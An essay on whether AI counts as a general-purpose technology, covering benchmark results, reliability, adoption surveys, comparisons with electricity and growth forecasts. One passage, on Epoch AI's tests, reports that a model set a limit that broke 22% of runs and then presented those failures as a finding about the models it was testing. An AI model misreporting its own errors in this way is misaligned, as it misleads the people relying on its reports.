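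METR found that horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, though they show similar exponential growth. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In its 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and scientific reasoning. Models have since become much better at using a screen, so that estimate is probably out of date.

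Judgement is a more current weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the less tidy tasks in the November report. Models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

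### Why the results disagree

AI looks close to professional standard on GDPval, fails five projects in six on the Remote Labor Index, and manages more than a day's work on METR's tasks. Task length seems an obvious explanation for the gap between the first two results. The median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index takes about 4.9 times as long as the median GDPval task. A system that succeeds on 70.9% of short tasks would complete 4.9 in a row about 18% of the time, which is close to Fable's 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index.

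But the match is probably a coincidence. 新智元 reports that the usual link between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is, found in programming, did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work seems to matter more. A model can write a long report entirely in text, but for a short animation it has to watch moving pictures and notice what a client would dislike. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the failed projects were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete. The standards also differ, because a GDPval grader chooses between two pieces of work, while a client decides whether to pay for one.

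Estimates also differ on how long a research task agents can complete 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One forecast is 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal estimates about 12 and 9 minutes.

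These ratios overstate METR's error. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's capability index, and it is about as long as the horizon METR measured at only 50% success. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps fall to 33 and 41 times, which are still large. One reason for them is that METR writes self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, while a researcher's request may be vague, depend on earlier conversations or be impossible. METR compares its tasks to work a new hire could do with little background, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work.

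In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but a person still had to fix their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, rather than as a result of its own setting.

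Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. The 65% average therefore covers only the harder tasks and understates how much of the routine work AI can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, in which the newer models still fell short of the employee standard.

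Models have even more room to improve on harder professional tests. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where advanced AI could be most valuable and left out government, property and insurance. A model could therefore score low on GDPx and high on GDPval, just as a good family doctor may fail an exam for surgeons.

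### What the tests leave out

None of the main tests exercises all four functions together:

| Test | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Reading files, then planning and producing a piece of work | Live speech, physical work, negotiation |
| Remote Labor Index | Perceiving images, sound and 3D shapes, and planning a long project | Conversation with the client, live speech, physical work |
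| METR's software tasks | Planning, and finding and fixing errors | Most perception, speech, dealing with other people |

Strategy is the largest omission, since no supplier, rival or awkward client responds to what the AI does. Andon Labs' simulated vending business includes such people, but no live speech. A test of the building manager's job would need an upset tenant on the phone, an insurer who wants to pay less, and a ceiling to inspect.

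Whole occupations are missing from AI tests too. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from a company that sells AI testing, counted the work tasks that had at least five questions in 29 sets of AI tests. Only 208 of 923 American occupations had at least one such task. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

Much of the work that language models can't do is physical. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks, which take up 34% of American working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3% of all job tasks. Anthropic found that robots or language models could do about 80% of tasks, measured by working time, and that much of the rest involves dealing closely with people. But a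 nurse who lifts a patient while explaining what will happen next needs both kinds of skill at once, so adding up the tasks that separate machines can do will overstate how many jobs they could take over.

### Capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual tests measure the wrong thing. They distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *reliability*, how dependably it does it. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they want developers to measure the two separately because reliability has lagged behind capability.

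Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time, with independent errors. In three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3³) but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time (0.7³). The first figure is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the task is possible, but a firm that does the task every morning needs the second.

OpenAI has reported a real example from its own research. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in November. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's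 models. Both reports can be true, because a system may complete some tasks that take days while failing more than half of those that take two to four hours.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor helped write, borrows from safety-critical fields such as aviation and divides reliability into four parts. An agent is *consistent* if it does the same thing when a task is repeated, and *robust* if it still works after small changes, such as a reworded request. It is *predictable* if it can indicate when it is likely to fail, and *safe* if its failures do little harm. The researchers tested 14 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

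The severity of failures matters, and an average success rate can hide it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Two assistants might each get 98% of bookings right, but one fails by sending the plumber an hour late and the other by paying the wrong contractor £50,000.

The best reply is that reliability is improving too. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model should complete four times in five. It rose a hundredfold in about three years, from 37 seconds for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to just over an hour in the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 50% horizon had reached that level about a year earlier. Because the two horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at even higher reliability to do the same.

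If that holds, reliability will mostly come with time, at least for software, but how long it will take is uncertain. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 14.5 hours in the same estimate, almost 14 times its 80% horizon. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about nine seconds, but that is too far from the data to take seriously. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so reliability may improve more slowly on untidy tasks than on tidy ones.

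People make mistakes too, and firms manage by having employees check one another's work. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise the AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. So a 99.5% success rate per function is stricter than most employers would require.

An unreliable system's usefulness to an employer depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, AI gets it right 80% of the time, and a person needs 20 minutes to check the result and two hours to redo it if it is wrong. The average time falls from 120 minutes to 44 (20 + 0.2 × 120). If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is 114, and the AI is hardly worth using. Even in the first case, the firm needs someone who can do the work. It can do without that person only if uncaught mistakes would cost less than checking.

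## Has AI spread more widely, and prompted more invention, than earlier technologies did?

Economists judge a technology by how people use it, because a firm that spends longer checking AI's work than doing the job itself will stop using AI, however well it scores on tests. They look for the three marks of a general-purpose technology: wide use, continual improvement, and further invention by its users. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) and the OECD's earlier *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* both find suggestive evidence that generative AI has all three. But steam, electricity and the computer have them too. Showing that AI is *more* general requires comparing it with an earlier technology on the same scale, ideally the same number of years after each was introduced, and few studies do that.

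### Patents and the generality index

A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on. If inventors in many fields cite the same patent, its idea was probably useful to all of them. Manuel Trajtenberg and co-authors turned this into a *generality index* in 1997:

generality = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²)

Each *s* is one field's share of the citations. If four fields each supply a quarter, the index is 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. If one field supplies 70% and three others 10% each, it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.48. If every citation comes from one field, it is 0. The index is also the chance that two citations picked at random come from different fields.

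Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, applied it to American patents granted between 1990 and 2019. They first had to decide which patents were about AI, and tried four methods:

| Method | AI patents found | Generality index |
|---|---|---|
| Search the text for terms such as "machine learning" | 67,187 | 0.76 |
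| Look for citations of scientific papers on AI | 178,004 | 0.73 |
| Use the World Intellectual Property Organization's codes and keywords | 158,652 | 0.72 |
| Use the US patent office's own machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | 0.68 |

A technology would score 0.76 if about four fields cited it equally, and 0.68 if about three did. All four methods agreed on only 1.36% of the patents. Some of the disagreement about AI's generality therefore comes from disagreement about what to count as AI, which is the problem Bender complains about.

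Judged by patent citations, AI is one of the broad technologies but does not stand out among them. American patents as a whole score higher on the index than AI patents do. This counts less against AI than it seems to, because the full set includes every field, so its citations come from everywhere almost by construction. Hötte and colleagues also counted how many broad fields cite the average patent, and on that measure AI patents score higher than patents as a whole. But patents in biochemistry, genetic engineering and climate technology do well on both measures.

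AI's score can't be compared directly with electricity's, because the index depends on how finely the analyst divides the fields. The same keyword patents score 0.76 across broad sections and 0.96 across narrow classes. The data also stop three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Job advertisements, research papers and exposed tasks

Patents record what people invent, which may differ greatly from what firms use, and citations take about a decade to accumulate. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) looked for an earlier signal in 202 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. It compared 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging, including blockchain, 3D printing, robotics and machine learning.

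To measure how widely each technology was used, they calculated how evenly its advertisements were spread across industries, using the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every industry has the same share and close to 1 if one industry has nearly all of them. They used research jobs to measure the other two marks. Many research jobs suggest that people are still improving a technology, and research jobs in many industries suggest that its users are inventing things with it.

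Of all the technologies compared, machine learning had the most research job advertisements in 2019, spread across the most industries. It ranked about fifth in overall use, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and a style of business software. Employers often asked for machine learning together with data science, data mining and similar skills, so Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the whole cluster is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology.

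This ranking compares contemporary technologies, so machine learning's lead over blockchain is weak evidence that it surpasses electricity. The method can't assess electricity, which spread long before online job boards existed. The only established general-purpose technology in the set is telecommunications, and the machine-learning cluster looked stronger in 2019 than telecommunications had in 2010. Goldfarb and colleagues call that comparison imperfect because telecommunications was already more mature. They also found that machine learning would have looked unremarkable in 2010, so a low early score can be badly misleading.

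Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, made a similar check on research papers. Deep learning's share of computer-science papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, and it grew in nearly every branch of the field. In most branches, deep-learning papers were also unusually common among the most cited. But all these papers are in computer science, so their growth doesn't show that industry adopted the technique.

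Tyna Eloundou and co-authors estimated how much of people's work language models could affect. They had people and GPT-4 judge which tasks were *exposed*, meaning that a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. Stackpole, in *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*, reports their finding that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

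Exposure is a judgement about what could happen. Engineers asked in 1900 which jobs electricity might one day affect could reasonably have named nearly all of them, decades before most of those workplaces had a motor. Baily and colleagues also cite a 2026 warning that exposure estimates are highly sensitive to the assumptions behind them. The figures support the forecasters' premise that almost every occupation includes mental work a machine might do, but we can't use them to rank AI above electricity because nobody has scored electricity in the same way.

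### How many firms and workers use AI?

Recent estimates of the share of firms using AI range from 17% to 88%. Baily and colleagues attribute most of that gap to which firms respond to each survey. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 businesses, most of them small. The 88% figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents are disproportionately large corporations.

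The adoption rate also depends on whether we count firms or workers. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers employed by firms that use it is higher than the share of firms that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms in the Census data used AI around the turn of the year, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services"; it then began asking about use in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025, and about 30% did under the new wording by February 2026. Part of the increase comes from the change in wording, so joining the two series would overstate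 the growth in adoption. In October 2026, the bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" after an executive order.

AI use did grow during the period when the U.S. Census Bureau's survey wording stayed the same. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it between 17% and 20% from December to May. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's summary of the same survey, reports that it reached about a quarter by early October. Three other sources measure use differently. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate-card company. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Gallup polls American employees.

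| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied, early October 2026 |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Willison, average of six surveys to early October 2026 |
| US businesses that paid for AI | More than 50% | St. Louis Fed, September 2026 |
| Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 |
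| US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| US employees who use it a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| US employees who use it daily | 16% | Gallup, August 2026 |

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

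Many workers started using AI before their employers adopted it, whereas workers could not have electrified a factory on their own. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two late-2025 surveys, in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work and about 18% of firms said they had adopted AI. In a 2023 survey that Stackpole cites, more than half of the people using generative AI at work had no formal approval.

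Gallup found daily AI users in every industry it reports, from 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance down to between 8% and 17% in seven others. That is wide for a product four years old, but use is still concentrated in some occupations. In a 2025 analysis of conversations with Claude, which Baily and colleagues summarise, programmers and scientists accounted for a far larger share of requests than of employment. Occupations with 87.6% of employment accounted for roughly their proportionate share of requests or less.

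### Electricity and the computer at the same age

AI has gained its first users faster than earlier technologies did. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that businesses have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

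They don't think this settles the matter, because the comparison ignores price and hours of use. A personal computer in the early 1980s cost a large part of a month's wages or more, and people who had paid that much tended to use it, whereas trying a chatbot is free. The finding still counts in AI's favour, but it measures speed of adoption, and a technology can reach many people quickly while doing only a few things for them.

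Electricity spread much more slowly. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) says American manufacturers began switching to electric power in the 1890s. It overtook steam only around 1920, and the transition lasted until the 1940s.

The economic historian Paul David explained why factories took so long to benefit from electricity. Mill owners who already had a working steam engine and a building full of shafts and belts had little reason to scrap them. Many replaced only the engine, with one large electric motor, and kept the shafts. Most of the gain came from rearranging the machines, which usually required a new building, often on a single storey. Owners put up new buildings when the old ones wore out or when business was growing. They also needed cheap power from a utility, and architects, electricians and managers who had learned what the new layout could do. Each of these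 conditions took years to meet, and a factory needed most of them at once.

Stackpole reports Andrew McAfee's argument that generative AI will avoid much of this delay. Electricity needed a transmission network before most people could use it, whereas people can use AI on devices they already own and instruct it in ordinary language. This difference is real, but AI owes its head start to older technologies, so the comparison with electricity is not quite fair. A closer comparison might be with the refrigerator, which was sold to households that already had electrical sockets.

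Firms still need to reorganise, however. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes none of its procedures is rather like a factory that attached a large electric motor to its old shafts. In Gallup's May 2026 survey of employees whose organisations had brought in AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked.

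The figures for electricity also measure something different. Historians who write that electricity overtook steam around 1920 mean that it supplied most of the power in factories. No survey measures the equivalent for AI, which would be the share of mental work it performs. Hours of use are a crude substitute. David put electric motors at under 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, and the executives' 1.5 hours a week is about 4% of a working week. By this measure, AI is now roughly where the electric motor was at the turn of the century, and it got there in much less time. The estimate could be too low, because an agent can do many hours of work after a few minutes of instruction, or too high, because executives may use AI more than cleaners or drivers do.

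### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a general explanation of why the use of AI lags behind what it can do. They distinguish *invention* (new AI methods and models) from *innovation* (products built on them) and *diffusion* (the spread of those products through society). A model that can recognise water damage in a photograph is an invention. An app that uses it to sort repair requests is an innovation. Diffusion happens as property companies buy the app, train their staff, and rewrite their contracts with plumbers and insurers.

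Each stage moves at its own pace. Better chips and algorithms speed up invention, but they don't speed up a hospital's safety reviews. On this account, a sudden jump in test scores is a poor guide to next year's economy. The obstacles that Baily and colleagues found in finance, healthcare, electricity and information firms fit this account well. They were regulation, skill shortages, the cost of adoption and some disappointing projects. Vinsel's argument in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) also fits. He argues that people are taking up generative AI in the ordinary way, with early users showing others what is possible and most people waiting until the benefit is obvious and the tool is easy to use.

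The stages are less separate for AI than they were for electricity, which needed a new appliance for nearly every household use. A tenant can get a chatbot's help with a letter to the landlord without waiting for someone to build a product for that purpose, so the innovation stage almost disappears for simple uses. The adoption figures reflect how easily people can put AI to new uses, which is probably also why so many employees adopted it before their firms did.

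It does much less to spread AI within organisations. In August 2026, 49% of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had brought in AI, but only 26% said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using it.

### How fast is it improving?

Nobody seriously disputes that AI keeps improving. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Carollo and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year.

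Steam engines improved far more slowly than AI has. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the heat in its coal into useful work, and the best engines of 1900 managed perhaps 20%. AI's algorithms improve by a similar factor in about three years. Computers have improved at a rate closer to AI's, and part of AI's progress comes from them. In Baily and colleagues' example, a graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while a $299 chip in 2024 performed 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing fell by an average of about a fifth a year over those 17 years.

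AI has improved faster than steam did, and very likely faster than electricity. But improving quickly doesn't make a technology general, since a chess engine can improve every year and still play only chess.

### Is AI a new way of inventing?

Users have begun to invent things with AI. Baily and colleagues list programming assistants, agents that book appointments and file insurance claims, and kits for connecting models to robots. They also count ChatGPT as an invention built on the underlying model, which seems generous. Most of the list is software made by software companies. Comparable inventions based on the electric motor included streetcars and vacuum cleaners, though inventors had decades to develop them.

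Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern made the bolder claim that the machine learning of the 2010s could be an *invention in the method of invention*, a tool that makes research itself more productive. The classic case is hybrid corn. Breeders found a procedure for breeding a superior plant for each locality, and they went on using it.

Such an invention affects growth differently because it raises the number of discoveries made each year. Suppose a country's researchers make 100 useful discoveries a year. A better light bulb is one more discovery, but a tool that makes the researchers 20% more productive adds 20 every year, or 200 over ten years. Cockburn and co-authors thought AI suited research that involves a laborious search, such as testing thousands of compounds in the hope that a few will work.

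Carollo and colleagues give three examples of AI speeding up research: AlphaFold's work on proteins, AI coding tools that accelerate AI research, and the 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem. That problem is whether solutions to the equations for moving fluids always stay well behaved. It is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. The computer checked well over a thousand cases, but Appel and Haken had worked out what needed checking. An AI system that can find the argument does part of the work that people did in 1976. Neither steam nor electricity contributed to a proof in that way.

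Baily and colleagues group research tools by what they help with: observing, analysing, communicating and organising. A microscope helps with observing, and the printing press with communicating. Generative AI helps with all four, since it can sharpen a blurred image of a galaxy, find patterns in a mass of text, draft a grant application, and simulate a drug trial or a factory. A conventional computer also helps with all four, so the better argument for AI is that it can do some of the reasoning that connects these tasks. When Baily and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question to them whether models learn the structure behind their data or rely on a collection of rules of thumb. The Navier–Stokes result is evidence against the rules-of-thumb view, at least in mathematics.

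It is less clear whether this means AI will prompt invention across the economy. A proof doesn't require a laboratory, a factory or a regulator's approval, and engineers were already designing aircraft with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations. Fields that depend on experiments will probably gain less, as Ben Jones and co-authors estimate.

The broader statistics are weaker evidence than they first appear. American patents related to AI rose by about half between 2018 and 2019 and have stayed at that level, according to Baily and colleagues, but the rise came before ChatGPT. Patents on AI also show that people are inventing AI, not that AI is helping them invent other things. About 60 listed companies a quarter now mention AI in connection with research in their conference calls, up sharply since 2023 but still a small fraction of all listed companies.

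Of the three marks, invention is the forecasters' best evidence that AI does something earlier technologies could not. That evidence so far comes mostly from mathematics and computing, where a computer can check most of the work.

### Why has productivity barely moved?

If AI were already transforming the economy, it should be making output per hour grow faster. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on aggregate productivity, and think the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

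Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reads the national figures more hopefully, and in March 2026 saw signs of AI in a large upward revision. The two readings are hard to reconcile from national data alone, because the data can show faster growth without showing its cause. But the pickup began before firms were using generative AI, so at least its early part needs another explanation, which favours Carollo and colleagues' reading.

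The simplest explanation for the small effect is that workers don't use AI much. A worker who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week on tasks that would otherwise have taken two hours saves half an hour in a 40-hour week, or 1.25%. If a third of workers do this, the economy gains about 0.4%, spread over several years. Statisticians routinely revise growth figures by that much, so AI could be helping millions of people without a noticeable change in those figures.

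A second explanation is the *productivity J-curve*, which Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found in firms' investments in information technology. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, measured productivity falls in the early years and rises later. For example, a firm of 100 people might assign five of them to redesign its work around AI. The firm would sell about 5% less in the meantime, and the statistics wouldn't count the five people's work as output, even though it is valuable. If the redesign later raised sales by 10%, productivity would end up well above where it started.

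The computer followed a similar path over a much longer period. Engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of system design by the end of the 1940s, but productivity surged only about fifty years later. As late as 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

The statistics may also miss some of AI's benefit. *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, from BEA, the agency that calculates American GDP, examines whether current measures are adequate for AI. If a family uses a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer to write a letter, they are better off, but GDP may fall. Users can also overestimate the benefit of their tools. Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains lagged behind those executives perceived.

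Baily and colleagues raise the possibility that machine learning and earlier software, which have added to productivity for years, are now contributing less. Generative AI would then have to replace that contribution just to keep growth where it is, so it could be a major technology without speeding up growth.

None of these explanations counts against AI as a general-purpose technology, since electricity and the computer also went through long periods with little visible benefit. But the J-curve alone is a poor reason for optimism, because a technology that never brings gains also begins with costs. The hospitals that still had higher costs six years after buying electronic records were not going through a temporary dip before a gain.

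The order in which firms benefit would distinguish a delay from a failure. If reorganisation is the obstacle, firms with the least to reorganise should gain first. Timothy Bresnahan, one of the two economists who introduced the idea of general-purpose technologies, saw this pattern in the AI that came before ChatGPT. Agrawal and colleagues report that by 2020 he thought only information-technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon had gained substantially, because they already had the data and could change their procedures quickly. For generative AI, evidence of a delay would be large measured gains at firms that were digital from the start, followed some years later by gains at insurers, builders and hospitals.

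## How does the answer change forecasts?

A forecaster who sees AI as another general-purpose technology can use the slow gains from electricity and computers as a guide. If AI can instead substitute for human labour in general, that history may mislead, because people still did most of the thinking when they used electricity and computers.

### Which past cases?

The most direct method is to assume that AI will raise productivity growth by roughly as much as earlier technological revolutions did. On this basis, Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate in *AI and Growth* that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. After ten years, productivity would be about 8% to 14% higher than without AI.

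*Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, also treats AI as the next in a series of general-purpose technologies. American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since. Returning to the old rate would take an extra 0.7 percentage points a year, slightly less than Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add.

Even forecasters who agree that AI is a normal technology have to choose which earlier technology it resembles. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timetable on the commercial web and cloud computing. Both spread much faster than electric motors because they ran on equipment that many firms already had.

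Others think AI should be compared with much older developments. Korinek's Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), places AI in a sequence that begins with spoken language and writing. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth sped up after farming began and again after the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration would have precedent. But two accelerations in about 10,000 years are too few to predict when a third will come or whether AI will cause it. They only show that growth need not stay near 2% just because it has for a long time.

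Besiroglu adds that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, which the leading economies can't do.

### Acemoglu's calculation

It is also possible to forecast AI's effects without choosing a past technology, by adding up the savings task by task, as Acemoglu did in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The method rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. When a task becomes cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly the saving multiplied by that task's share of the economy:

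productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu fills in the formula as follows:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work done in the United States, weighted by wages.
2. Within ten years, firms could profitably use AI for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of the total.
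3. In two experiments, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of most work, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

GDP would rise slightly more, by 0.93% to 1.16%, because firms would also invest more. Acemoglu then lowers the productivity figure to 0.53% because he argues that at least 27% of the affected tasks are hard for AI to learn and would bring only about a quarter of the usual gain. These figures are all far below Aghion and Bunel's, although neither forecast assumes that AI replaces labour in general.

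Wider generality would change the first two steps. An AI system that performs more cognitive functions can affect more tasks, and if new uses take less work to set up, firms can profitably hand over more of those tasks. The first row below uses Acemoglu's numbers, and the others are illustrations:

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Profitable share | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
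| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI affects more tasks | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| New uses are also cheap to set up | 50% | 80% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| AI also saves more on each task | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% |

In this formula, making new uses cheap has a larger effect than widening the range of tasks. The formula also limits how much generality alone can add. If AI did every task in the economy but saved only 14.4% on each, productivity would rise by 14.4% over ten years, or less than 1.5% a year. Double-digit annual growth would need either much larger savings or some process the formula omits.

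Acemoglu's inputs are also getting old. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision and the 27% from experiments with early chatbots, so both probably understate what AI can do in late 2026. The calculation also leaves out changes in how science works, because Acemoglu thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. That assumption looks less safe now that AI has resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, although a proof by itself adds almost nothing to GDP.

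### How growth could accelerate

Acemoglu's formula gives a one-time gain. Once AI has made a task 14.4% cheaper, the economy is larger, but its growth returns to the old rate unless something keeps improving.

Machines may improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines' productivity in the tasks they perform has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Moving a task from a person to a machine therefore saves more each year. If AI moved another 20% of tasks to machines, annual growth would rise by roughly 0.6 percentage points (0.2 × 3), as long as those tasks kept their share of spending.

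A much larger acceleration is possible if machines can do nearly everything. At present, doubling the number of machines while keeping the same number of workers raises output by only about a third, because there aren't enough people to use them all. If machines could also do the workers' tasks, doubling the machines would double output, and part of that output could pay for still more machines. The growth rate would then be:

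growth = share of output invested × yearly output per £1 of capital − depreciation

Suppose a fully automated economy invests 20% of its output each year and its capital loses 5% of its value. If £1 of capital produces 29p of output a year, about the present ratio, the economy would grow by only 0.8% a year. If £1 of capital produces £1 a year, it would grow by 15%. Full automation therefore leads to rapid growth only if the machines also produce a lot for what they cost.

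Automated research could bring that about. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the chapter that set out much of this theory, distinguishes AI that makes goods from AI that helps to produce new ideas. If AI systems can do research, a larger economy can run more of them, and their discoveries make the next machines cheaper or better. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could make growth about ten times faster. They consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none decisively rules this out. Their conclusion concerns whether such growth is possible and gives little idea of how likely it is.

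Any necessary task that stays with people would slow this process, as in the weak-link models of a single job. For example, a laboratory with a thousand AI chemists and one person to run the experiments would soon have a backlog. In a review quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, the economist Ben Jones wrote that as technologies improve, we are increasingly left "struggling with what those technologies don't do".

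### From 2% to 20% a year

Amodei suggested in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might make sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year possible. He was assuming the "powerful AI" the essay describes, which can do almost any mental work and needs little supervision.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) quote a similar figure of 10% to 15% from Amodei. They agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but they think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline but stress that it is very uncertain.

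Their baseline is more dramatic than it sounds. An economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it grows to ten times its original size in 15 years and a hundred times in 30.

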